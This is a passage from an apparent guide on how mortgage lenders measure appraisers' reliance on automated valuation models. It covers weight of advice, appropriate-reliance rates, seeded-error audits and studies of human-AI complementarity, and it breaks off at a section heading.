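All three appraisers who were given a target reached it, two of them to the dollar, while the three who weren't given one came in well below it. The appraisers with a target used more expensive comparables. In the first pair, these averaged $158,000, against about $132,000 for the appraiser without a target. Six appraisals of one house are a small sample, and they don't show whether the appraisers anchored on the number or wanted to please the customer. In either case, the remedy is not to mention the target.

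Reforms after the financial crisis separated lending staff from the choice of appraiser. The share of Fannie Mae purchase loans with appraisals at or above the sale price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. Fout, Mota and Rosenblatt (2020), in *When Appraisers Go Low, Contracts Go Lower*, suggest one reason. The lender chooses a management company, which chooses an appraiser who often works alone and is easy to replace. The appraiser may never speak to the loan officer but still know which valuation would suit everyone involved.

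Fout's group also found that low appraisals only slightly reduced the share of loans that reached Fannie Mae, and added only two or three days to the time before closing. The most common outcome was that the buyer negotiated a lower price. An appraiser who confirms an excessive price to avoid a delay may therefore cost the buyer thousands of dollars.

#### Whether to hide the contract price

Eriksen's group recommends not giving appraisers the contract price. This would remove the target, but the contract also contains information that a valuer needs. If the seller has agreed to pay $10,000 of the buyer's costs, a price of $400,000 is effectively $390,000. Current rules also require appraisers to analyse the contract. A compromise is to release the contract after the appraiser has recorded an initial value, and to keep both figures on file.

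Lenders also need to check that secrecy rules are followed. In refinancing, nobody may tell the appraiser the owner's estimate of the home's value, yet Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that about 7% of 9 million refinance appraisals matched it exactly. They argue that coincidence and rounding can't explain this. The exact matches were concentrated among certain appraisers, so a lender can count how often each appraiser's value equals a figure the appraiser shouldn't have seen, and investigate those with unusually high counts.

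### A specimen review

The sequence below applies these choices to the running example, treated here as a refinancing. It assumes that the reviewer is the same appraiser who valued the house at $440,000 without the model. All the details are invented.

1. **Prepare the file.** Someone with no stake in the loan removes the model's estimate, the $320,000 loan amount and any value the owner has suggested. The reviewer receives the address, the property records and the valuation date.
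2. **Inspect the house.** The records give a floor area of 1,600 square feet. The reviewer measures 1,700, because the records omit a small extension at the back, and takes photographs of it.
3. **Record a first value.** The reviewer chooses three comparables, adjusts their prices and writes down $440,000, with a likely range of $410,000 to $470,000. The software saves this with the time, and nobody can alter it.
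4. **Compare the facts.** The software shows the facts behind the model's estimate but not the estimate. It marks the difference in floor area. The reviewer submits the measurement and photographs, and a data specialist runs the model again with the correct area.
5. **Show the model's results.** The reviewer sees the new range, $348,500 to $471,500, and then both estimates. The model gave $400,000 without the extension and gives $410,000 with it.
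6. **Investigate the remaining gap.** The extension explains $10,000 of the original $40,000 difference. The model's list of comparables includes a similar house two streets away that sold six weeks ago for $404,000, which the reviewer had missed. The reviewer confirms the sale in the public record and uses it to replace an older one from a stronger market. The adjusted prices now run from $402,000 to $418,000.
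7. **Look for evidence against the new figure.** The reviewer searches for recent sales that would support $440,000 and finds one, but that house has a much larger garden.
8. **Record the decision.** The reviewer settles on $410,000 and gives two reasons, the missing extension and the overlooked sale.
9. **Get a second opinion.** The reviewer's value has changed by almost 7%, which is above the lender's 5% trigger. A second reviewer receives the inspection facts and all the comparables, with no valuations and no indication of who chose which sale. This reviewer's value is $415,000, close enough for the lender to accept $410,000.

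The second opinion is the best evidence that the first reviewer did not simply look for a reason to agree with the model's figure after seeing it, because the second reviewer had seen neither value. If the second reviewer had rejected the overlooked sale as a poor match and arrived at $438,000, the lender would have had good reason to suspect anchoring and ask the two reviewers to compare their evidence.

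The full sequence takes hours, and for this borrower it doesn't change the decision. The $320,000 loan is 73% of the reviewer's first value, $440,000, and 78% of the final value, $410,000, both within the 80% limit. A $340,000 loan would have been 77% of the first value but 83% of the final one, and the lender would have had to reduce or refuse it.

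## Measuring how far reviewers rely on the model

A lender can calculate how far its reviewers move toward the model if it stores the reviewer's first figure, the model's figure and the final figure for each file, as in the specimen review. Reviewers' answers about whether they trust the model are a poor substitute for these figures, though they are easier to collect.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

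Reliance here means the extent to which the reviewer's final figure depends on the model's. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that people report in surveys and interviews. A reviewer who thinks the model is poor may still copy its figure when tired, and one who admires it may still check every comparable. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires some evidence of what the house was worth.

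People who say they rely on an AI system follow its advice more often, but the correlation is only moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it was 0.425, so stated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Stated reliance was somewhat higher among people who used the system's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. A survey can still show why reviewers distrust the model, for example because it does badly on flats above shops.

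### Weight of advice

The usual measure of reliance on a numerical estimate is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first figure to the model's that the reviewer moves:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) / (model's figure − first figure)

In the running example, the reviewer started at $440,000, saw $400,000 and finished at $410,000:

(410,000 − 440,000) / (400,000 − 440,000) = −30,000 / −40,000 = 0.75

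A weight of 0 means the reviewer kept their first figure, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the model's. Values outside that range are possible.

| First figure | Model's figure | Final figure | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $440,000 | $400,000 | $440,000 | 0 |
| $440,000 | $400,000 | $410,000 | 0.75 |
| $440,000 | $400,000 | $390,000 | 1.25 |
| $440,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 | −0.25 |
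| $401,000 | $400,000 | $405,000 | −4 |

The weight people give to advice seems to depend heavily on who they think is advising them. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students in Osaka to read 30 news articles and estimate what percentage of each a person had written. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. They gave ChatGPT an average weight of 0.592 and other students 0.326, although both sources were off by about 28 percentage points on average. The students could not check either source's accuracy during the task. When the researchers repeated the ChatGPT condition in 2025, the average weight was 0.505.

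#### When the two figures nearly agree

A small change can produce an extreme weight when the reviewer's first figure is close to the model's. In the last row of the table, the reviewer changed the figure by only 1%, perhaps after noticing a new boiler, but the weight is −4. If the first figure had been identical to the model's, the formula would have divided by zero. Fu and Hanaki had to drop 116 of their 2,610 cases for that reason.

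*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses two remedies. One is to drop cases where the figures are close together, limit the remaining weights to between 0 and 1, and average them for each person before averaging across people. Limiting the weights keeps extreme values out of the average, but it also hides reviewers who deliberately move away from the model.

The other remedy is to pool the cases and find the single weight that best fits all the movements:

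pooled weight = sum of (gap × movement) / sum of (gap²)

The gap is the model's figure minus the reviewer's first figure, and the movement is the reviewer's final figure minus the first. Large gaps count for more in the pooled weight. For the second and fifth rows of the table, the pooled weight is about 0.75, while the simple average is −1.6, which is meaningless. An office should calculate gaps and movements as percentages, because in dollars a few mansions would determine the result.

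#### What the number leaves out

The measure needs the reviewer's first figure to be a real estimate. A reviewer who enters a quick guess because the software requires one has little reason to keep it, so the weight will be high however accurate the model's figure is. An office should also decide in advance which of the model's figures counts as the advice. In the specimen review, the model gave $400,000 before the reviewer reported the missing extension and $410,000 afterwards. The weight is 0.75 measured against the first of these figures and 1 measured against the second.

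Very different habits can also produce the same average weight. Ten reviewers who always move halfway to the model's value have an average weight of 0.5, and so do ten of whom five copy the model and five ignore it. Fu and Hanaki therefore analysed separately whether people used the advice and how far they moved if they did. When the advice was further from their own estimate, people were more likely to use it, but those who did moved a smaller fraction of the way.

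The weight also doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to move. The reviewer in the specimen moved to $410,000 partly because of a comparable sale they had missed. A tired reviewer who made the same move without looking at anything would have the same weight.

### The best average weight

The previous section's formula for combining two independent, unbiased figures can show whether a weight of 0.75 is too high. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10% for the reviewer's first figures and 6% for the model's. To see where the formula comes from, write w for the weight on the model. The error in the final figure is then

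(1 − w) × reviewer's error + w × model's error

The variance of that error, in squared percentage points, is

(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 6²

The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

w = 10² / (10² + 6²) = 100 / 136 ≈ 0.74

The reviewer's weight of 0.75 is therefore almost ideal for an average file. The combined figure has a standard deviation of 5.1%, compared with 6% for the model alone. With these errors, any weight on the model between about 0.47 and 1 gives a more accurate figure than the model alone, so an average weight of 0.6 isn't a reason for an office to retrain its staff.

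Independence matters more, because a reviewer who works from the same records and comparables as the model will tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the model rises to 0.92. At 0.6 it reaches 1, so the reviewer's first figure adds nothing useful. A reviewer who inspects the house is valuable largely because their errors have different causes.

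An office can estimate the best weight from its own files by using the pooled formula with the sale price in place of the final figure:

best weight = sum of (gap × (price − first figure)) / sum of (gap²)

This version allows for correlated errors, and random noise in the prices averages out. It requires homes that have sold, and first figures from reviewers who hadn't seen the contract price. With the errors above and price noise of 5%, 100 sales would be enough to estimate the best weight to within about 0.12. The office can then compare this estimate with the weight its reviewers gave the model on the same files.

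#### How a good average can hide failure

Using the best average weight on every file is the best choice only for a reviewer who can't tell good estimates from bad ones. Suppose the model's estimates are sound on 90 files and seriously wrong on ten. One reviewer gives the model a weight of 0.75 on every file. Another gives it 0.82 on the 90 files and 0.1 on the other ten, which also averages about 0.75.

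Suppose one of the ten is a house worth $333,000 that the model values at $400,000. Both reviewers start at $340,000. The first finishes at $385,000, almost 16% too high, and the second at $346,000, about 4% too high. Only the second has kept most of the model's error out of the valuation, which is what the lender pays reviewers to do, but both would have the same average weight in a monthly report.

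### Scoring right and wrong moves

Reviewers' skill at telling good estimates from bad shows up only when the office scores individual files. It first has to decide what counts as right. It might choose a tolerance band of 10%, so that a figure is right if it is within 10% of the later sale price and wrong otherwise. The informative files are those where the reviewer's first figure and the model's fall on different sides of this line. They have four possible outcomes, using the classification that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

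| First figure | Model's figure | Final figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The office can turn these outcomes into two rates:

correct reliance rate = own errors corrected / files where only the model was right

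correct self-reliance rate = own right figures kept / files where only the reviewer was right

Suppose an audit finds 40 files where only the model was right. The reviewers corrected their own error in 30 of these, a rate of 0.75. In another 20 files, only the reviewer was right. The reviewers kept their valuation in eight of these, a rate of 0.40, and replaced a correct valuation with a wrong one in the other 12.

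These rates are imprecise because few files qualify. The plausible range is about 0.60 to 0.86 for the first rate and 0.22 to 0.61 for the second, so the office could easily mistake chance variation for a change in its reviewers' habits.

The office needs both rates, because a change in procedure can raise one without helping the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on whether the system gave combined advice or broke it down by type of data. But they didn't help people tell right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

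#### Files the rates leave out

Neither rate includes files where the reviewer and the model were both right or both wrong at the start. Von Felten and colleagues explain that when a person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or reached the same conclusion independently. Excluding these files makes sense when measuring reliance, but the ones where the reviewer and the model make the same mistake may cost a lender most, so the office should report their number separately.

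Tolerance bands suit multiple-choice questions better than prices. Suppose the house in the running example later sells for $333,000. The reviewer's first figure of $440,000, the model's $400,000 and the reviewer's final $410,000 are all wrong, but moving toward the model's figure cut the reviewer's error from 32% to 23%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) accepts that following wrong advice in estimation tasks can be appropriate if the advice is less wrong than the person's own answer. An office can similarly report how many percentage points of error each move added or removed.

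Near the edge of the band, a small difference between two figures can also make one count as right and the other as wrong. If the house sells for $372,000, the model's figure is just inside the band and the reviewer's final figure is just outside it. Repeating the audit with bands of 8% and 12% shows whether the result depends on such cases.

### Separating too much reliance from poor judgement

A reviewer can lose accuracy by following the model too often, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong files. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate the loss from each. They define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI system when its answer differs from their own. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the same information.

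The 60 audited files can serve as an example if the office treats each final figure as a choice between the reviewer's first figure and the model's.

| Way of choosing | Times the model was followed | Right figures |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the reviewer's first figure | 0 | 20 |
| Always take the model's | 60 | 40 |
| The reviewers' actual choices | 42 | 38 |
| Perfect choices, but following the model 42 times | 42 | 58 |
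| Perfect choices | 40 | 60 |

The reviewers followed the model in 70% of these files, and the ideal share was 67%. An office that compared only these two percentages would miss most of the reviewers' avoidable errors. A perfect judge who also had to follow the model 42 times would have got 58 files right, 20 more than the reviewers did. Those 20 files are the discrimination loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong files. The reliance loss, which comes from following the model in two more files than ideal, was only two files.

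Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that good judgement could add to the better of the two fixed policies. Here the better policy is to always take the model's figure, which is right 40 times. Perfect judgement would add 20 more right figures, so the reliance loss is 10% and the discrimination loss is 100%.

The 60 right figures in the last row are too high a benchmark, because reaching it would require knowing the sale prices in advance. The framework also has a lower benchmark, found by grouping similar cases and making the best single choice for each group. If the best rule that uses only the information on file, such as never following the model when a recorded fact is wrong, would have got 50 right, the reviewers could reasonably have avoided 12 mistakes instead of 22.

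The two losses need different remedies. Reviewers who follow the model too often may only need to know its error rate. Those who follow it on the wrong files need help recognising its mistakes, for example from a list of facts missing from its data. A remedy aimed at one loss will probably affect the other too, as Guo and colleagues concede.

#### Three studies reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, and in each it changed the original conclusion or made it more precise. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this that even an ideal judge would have gained little from human opinions. No explanation could have made those opinions useful, so the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations help.

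The second used questions from the American law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the system too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the system's answers to accept.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the system's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. For a lender, this suggests that having reviewers record their own figure before seeing the model's may stop them from following the model too often, but may not help them notice which estimates are wrong.

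#### Extending the idea to prices

This framework covers a choice between two answers, but a reviewer can settle on any price. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a version that works for prices. It measures how much the model's figure, used as well as possible, could add to the information already in the person's own figures. An office could estimate this by predicting sale prices from reviewers' first figures alone, then from those figures and the model's together. If the second set of predictions is much better, the model's figures contain information that the reviewers' first figures lack.

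The researchers tested the idea on 421 people with no special knowledge of housing. Each person priced 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's estimates. Two models had nearly equal average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two facts that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them, and the second used only facts that people understood. Across all types of explanation, the first model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96.

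That difference is small, and explanations made a larger one. Explanations that highlighted the features where the first model could add most to people's own judgement cut errors by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for ordinary explanations. The experiment created the advantage by disguising the two facts, so professional reviewers might gain less. A lender choosing between two equally accurate models should still prefer the one whose errors are less like those of its reviewers.

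### Thin evidence on professionals

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review from April 2026, began with 729 search results and found only 22 experiments that measured it from behaviour. They sort these into three views:

- The traditional view, in ten studies, compares only the advice and the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.
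- The appropriateness view, in another ten, also uses the first decision and produces the two rates in the audit above.
- The dominance view, in two, asks whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), it uses odds ratios instead of proportions.

Two offices with identical files could publish different over-reliance rates if they use different views of reliance. Suppose the reviewer and the model both overvalue a run-down house, and the final figure is also too high. Under the traditional view, this is over-reliance. The appropriateness view excludes the file because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the model. Under the dominance view, it is detrimental reliance.

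Most of this research also differs greatly from valuation work. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, usually recruited online, and seven studies simulated the AI system. In only one study did participants estimate a value instead of choosing between categories. An experienced appraiser might resist bad advice better than these participants did, or might be more confident and ignore good advice.

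Raees and Papangelis count seven positive effects, five negative and six with no explicit effect from attempts to improve reliance. Making people think before accepting advice helped, as did second opinions. Explanations based on examples or on the model's features generally made no difference, and neither did showing the system's uncertainty, though only one study tested that. Hard tasks and poor first impressions of the system were among the factors with negative effects. The counts can't show which method works best because the studies measured different things on different tasks.

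### Measures for a working office

Sale prices arrive slowly, and many homes don't sell at all. Without waiting for sales, an office can learn something about how far reviewers rely on the model from its ordinary records. It can learn more from tests in which it knows the right answer or controls what the reviewer sees.

#### Override rates

The override rate is the share of reviewed files in which the reviewer changes the model's figure. It can reveal that reviewers are missing errors. If a dip sample shows that 2% of estimates are seriously wrong and reviewers override only 1%, they are missing at least half of the serious errors, even if every override is justified.

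A higher override rate proves much less, because teams with the same rate can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 files containing 20 serious errors, and each overrides the model on 50 files, a rate of 5%. The first team's overrides catch 16 of the errors, while the second team's catch one, which is about what it would catch by choosing 50 files at random.

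The override rate also depends on which files reviewers see. Those who see only flagged files should override more often than those who see a random selection, so the office should compare reviewers only on randomly assigned files. It should also report the size and direction of changes, because a reviewer can appear independent by changing many figures by only $500. If most overrides raise the value just enough for the loan to go ahead, the office should check whether sales staff are pressuring reviewers.

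Publishing a target for overrides would be a mistake, because reviewers would meet it by changing sound estimates, which would harm the borrowers in those files. It would be safer to have a second person check overrides that change a lending decision and a random sample of files where the reviewer agreed with the model.

#### Bunching at the model's figure

If reviewers copy the model, their final figures will cluster around its estimates. The office can plot the percentage difference between each final figure and the model's estimate, and count how many figures are within 1%.

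The count of final figures within 1% of the model's estimate needs a benchmark. Suppose reviewers' and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10% and 6%. About 7% of reviewers' first figures, made without seeing the estimate, would then fall within 1% of it. If reviewers then averaged their figures with the model's, using the weights that minimise error, about 25% of final figures would. A share of 70% would be hard to explain unless many reviewers were accepting the estimate as it stood.

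Even that wouldn't prove bad judgement, since accepting an accurate estimate is often sensible. The model's estimate may also match the value the loan needs. In the running example, both are $400,000, because the loan is $320,000 and the limit is 80% of the value. A reviewer who writes $400,000 might be copying the model or trying to get the loan approved. The office can distinguish these explanations by looking at files where the two figures are far apart.

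Clusters can also form at the office's own thresholds. If a change of more than 5% triggers a second opinion and many changes are between 4.5% and 5%, reviewers are probably avoiding the extra check. This analysis uses finished files, so it poses little risk to clients. If a reviewer's files show a cluster, the office should recheck some of them, including those for any loans that haven't closed, before anyone accuses the reviewer of copying.

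#### Time per file and checking behaviour

Time records can prove that a reviewer skipped something, because nobody can open six sale records, compare the photographs and form a view of a house in 40 seconds. A short time can still be reasonable for the tenth identical flat in one building. Long times are weaker evidence of a careful review, because the recorded time includes interruptions such as phone calls.

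Records of what the reviewer opened are more informative. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend tracking whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. They suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate over-reliance even when the usual measures look good. A reviewer who accepts 98% of estimates and never opens a comparable may have had an accurate model so far, but would probably miss its next serious error.

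Reviewers who know about the log can open every document without reading it. They can also wait out a minimum time per file without reading, and the minimum delays borrowers with simple cases. The office could instead have someone else review a random sample of the files reviewed fastest each week, before the loans close.

#### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the office plants to see whether reviewers catch it. The office might raise an estimate by 20% or remove a storey from the records. Because it knows the right answer, it doesn't have to wait for a sale to check the reviewers' work. The share of seeded errors that reviewers correct directly measures their catch rate.

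That rate was the main unknown in the earlier cost calculation, where a $150 review paid for itself only if reviewers caught at least 37.5% of serious errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the lender still can't be sure that review pays for itself. Catching 50 of 100 would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%, and the lender could then be sure because the whole range is above 37.5%.

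The test also gives a rough estimate of the real errors that reviewers miss:

real errors in the batch ≈ real errors caught / share of seeds caught

If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, the batch probably contained about 60 real errors, of which they missed 30. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A missing storey is easier to notice than a slightly wrong view of the neighbourhood, so an office that plants only missing storeys will overestimate the share of real errors its reviewers catch. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the model has made. The test also needs unaltered files, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

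Choosing how often to seed errors is also difficult, because people may miss more errors when errors are rare. If one file in ten has a seeded error, reviewers may become unusually alert. If one in 50 does, a team of ten who each check 15 files a day would need almost seven working weeks to see 100 seeded errors. Even at one in 50, seeding would double the number of serious errors reviewers see if the real rate is 2%.

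A planted error must never reach a client. The simplest protection is to plant errors in copies of finished files, with the names removed, and mix them into the reviewers' normal queue. If the office has to use a live file, the software should store the correct version separately and block any decision until someone has restored it. Nobody should ask a licensed appraiser to sign a report based on false facts. The office should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when. It should also avoid judging a reviewer on only a few planted errors.

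#### Randomly withholding the estimate

An office can test how seeing the model's estimate affects reviewers by hiding it in a random selection of files. Because the selection is random, any large difference in final figures between the files with the estimate and those without it is probably due to showing the estimate. The office cannot prove this effect from its ordinary records.

Suppose the office hides the estimate in 200 files and shows it in another 200. The final figures differ from the model's by 9% on average when reviewers can't see it, and by 3% when they can. Showing the estimate has closed two-thirds of the gap. If reviewers don't overshoot, this is roughly an average weight of advice of

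1 − 3% / 9% ≈ 0.67

The office can calculate this number without asking reviewers for a first figure on files where they see the estimate. But it can't calculate a weight for each file, and the average may hide large differences in how reviewers behave. If it has later sale prices, the office can use the same test to check whether seeing the estimate makes the final figures more accurate.

Reviewers can spoil the comparison by looking up a published estimate online or asking a colleague for the model's estimate. They may also work harder when they notice the estimate is missing. Managers can spoil the comparison by restoring the estimate in difficult files, so the software should randomly choose which files omit it and record every exception.

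Clients shouldn't get a worse service because the model's value is withheld from their reviewer. The office should hide only that value and still show known facts, such as a record of flood damage. Once the reviewer has recorded a figure, the software can reveal the model's value, and a second reviewer can examine any gap of more than 10% before the lender decides. The test should use the reviewer's original figure, while the client should get the figure settled on after the reveal. If early results show that one group's valuations are clearly less accurate, the office should end the test.

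### When the output is a drafted report

A language model may write several pages of an appraisal report instead of giving one number. The office can still calculate a weight of advice for the final value, but that measure misses most of the model's influence. An appraiser might change the drafted value from $400,000 to $410,000 and leave the choice of comparables, the adjustments and the description of the area as the model wrote them.

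Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures designed for single answers don't work well for such text, because a draft can be partly right and a person can accept only part of it. They suggest using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. Dividing it by the length of the text makes reports of different lengths comparable. They also suggest using software that compares the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, so that rewording alone doesn't count as disagreement.

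Edit distance is easy to calculate and can identify reports that nobody changed, but it is a poor measure of judgement. Adding "not" to "the roof has been replaced" is a tiny edit that could change the value by thousands of dollars. An appraiser might also rewrite every paragraph in their own style and still keep a comparable sale that never took place.

Dividing the draft into separate factual statements and checking each one is more useful. Suppose a draft contains 20 statements, three of them wrong. If the appraiser corrects one of the three and wrongly changes one of the 17 true statements, the correction rate is 1 in 3 and the rate of keeping true statements is 16 in 17. These rates resemble the two in the audit, but without a first version by the appraiser, they don't show what the appraiser would have written alone.

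Checking the draft statement by statement also can't reveal what it leaves out. If the draft omits damp in the basement, the appraiser has no sentence to correct. The appraiser should therefore list the important facts and defects from the inspection before opening the draft. This list serves the same purpose as the first figure in an ordinary review, and the office can count how many of the listed items reach the final report.

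Appraisers may also build a report over a long exchange with the model, asking for a paragraph, objecting and asking again. The model can then influence the report at several points. A comparable it suggested in its first reply may shape everything that follows, even if the appraiser later rewrites the text. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much people adopt at each turn. To do this, a valuation office would need to keep the whole exchange, with dates and versions, not just the last draft.

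Seeded errors also work for text. The office can take an old report, insert an invented sale or delete the mention of a known defect, and ask an appraiser to review it as a test. It should score false statements and omissions separately, because an appraiser who checks every sentence against the records may catch nearly all the false statements but few of the omissions.

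## Checking whether person and model together do better than either alone

An office can know that its reviewers follow the model sensibly on most files without knowing whether their review improves the valuations. To find out, it has to compare three figures for each property with the later sale price: the reviewer's value without the model, the model's estimate, and the reviewer's final value after seeing that estimate.

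The comparison can give the wrong answer if it leaves out the reviewer alone, the model alone or the two together. Suppose a reviewer's average error falls from 10% to 7% with the help of a model whose own average error is 6%. The model has made the reviewer more accurate, but the lender would have had more accurate valuations from the model alone. The same was true in the previous section's audit, where the model alone was right slightly more often than the reviewers' final figures.

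Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "complementary team performance" for a result that neither the person nor the AI system can reach alone, and note that researchers have rarely observed it. A later version of the paper gives an invented example of 25 decisions, in which the AI system gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but both are wrong on only five. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would make five mistakes. The team makes nine, so it beats both members but misses much of the possible gain. Prices leave more room for improvement than yes-or-no decisions, because a value between the person's figure and the model's can be closer to the truth than either.

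The office also has to count serious errors separately, because reviewers can lower the average error without correcting any serious ones. It should report how many serious errors the reviewers removed and how many they introduced.

### Why independent errors matter

Two estimates are worth combining when they go wrong for different reasons. Write σ₁ for the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors, σ₂ for the model's and ρ for the correlation between them. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weighted average has errors with a standard deviation of

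σ₁σ₂ × √[(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)]

The table uses the errors from the previous section, 10% for the reviewer and 6% for the model. The last column applies the improvement to a $400,000 house.

| Correlation | Error of the best mix | Improvement on the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | about $3,400 |
| 0.3 | 5.7% | about $1,100 |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | about $160 |
| 0.6 | 6.0% | none |

If a reviewer has seen the model's estimate and chosen comparables to fit it, their errors could easily have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's. Combining the two estimates, even with the best possible weights, then adds almost nothing to average accuracy.

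An office can calculate the best weight on the model from sold homes, as in the previous section, without estimating the correlation. If that weight is 1 or more, the reviewers' first figures add nothing useful. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) illustrates, with Californian housing data, how the benefit of mixing two estimates depends on the direction and size of their disagreement. Those data are median values for whole districts, so the example demonstrates the mathematics rather than the work of valuing individual houses.

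### Evidence from other fields

According to Guo and colleagues, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The many experiments it pooled used AI systems that are now old. Better models may not solve the problem, though, because a more accurate model leaves a person fewer mistakes to correct.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found some support for this in seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, covers cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's and the clinician kept it.

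| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinician right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
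| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in only three studies, and in all three the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the final decisions were better than the clinicians' first answers but worse than the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues prove that a person and a model together do better than either alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the model. The proof assumes that the model is more accurate overall than the person, and that the person never changes an answer on which the two agree. A valuation office can apply this test by counting a figure as right if it is within 10% of the sale price.

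These results may understate how well people and real tools work together. All four studies that failed used simulated AI systems, while the two that used real ones, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, succeeded. Seven studies are too few to show whether using a real system made the difference.

A formula can combine the reviewer's judgement with the model's. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* collects separate judgements from people and machines and weights them by how confident each is. Adding a person's judgement helped even on a test where language models had clearly beaten human experts. A lender could similarly record the reviewer's first figure separately from the model's estimate and calculate a weighted average. The reviewer would then not have to choose the right weight, but the formula couldn't detect an extension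 missing from the data.

### The Vienna experiment

Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons with property professionals in *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis of experts, machine learning, and hybrid approaches*. They trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method similar to LightGBM, on 21,736 sales of newly built apartments in Vienna from 2018 to 2022. The model used 165 facts about each sale, mostly about location.

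Thirteen experts, seven appraisers and six estate agents, then estimated the price per square metre of 15 apartments that had sold in the second half of 2023. They valued five under each of three conditions:

- In condition A, they had the same data as the model and no other tools.
- In condition B, they used their own methods, with a map, nearby sales from 2022 and local price trends. They could use other tools but not databases of sale prices.
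- In condition C, they had everything from condition B and the model's estimate. The researchers told them that this estimate came from a human expert and had an average error of about 15%.

With only the model's data, the experts had an average error of 18.3%, compared with 10.5% for the model. When they used their own methods, their error fell to 11.7%, compared with 9.1% for the model on the same apartments. The experts came closer to the price than the model did in 37% of cases in condition A, 46% in B and 55% in C. According to the paper's abstract, experts were most accurate when they worked with the model.

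The error figures give little support for that conclusion. The model was easier to beat in condition C because it was badly wrong on two of the five apartments, which raised its average error to 13.8%. To make conditions B and C comparable, the researchers removed two apartments from each, leaving the model with an average error of about 5.5% in both. On the remaining apartments, the experts' average error was 9.1% without the model's estimate and 9.6% with it, so the model alone was the most accurate.

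A few very poor valuations account for much of this. Eight of the 13 experts had smaller errors in condition C, and the median expert's error fell from 9.8% to 4.8%, slightly below the model's. But one expert overvalued an apartment by 72%. Without that valuation, the experts' average error in condition C would have been about 8.0%, lower than in condition B but still higher than the model's. An office that looked only at the median error would have missed the valuations most likely to cause a loss.

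The five experts who did worse in condition C included the four who had been most accurate in condition B. Kmen and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have conflicted with the judgement of highly experienced people, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Someone with an average error of 1.5% on three apartments was probably lucky, and will usually do worse on the next three with or without a model.

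#### Large errors in Vienna

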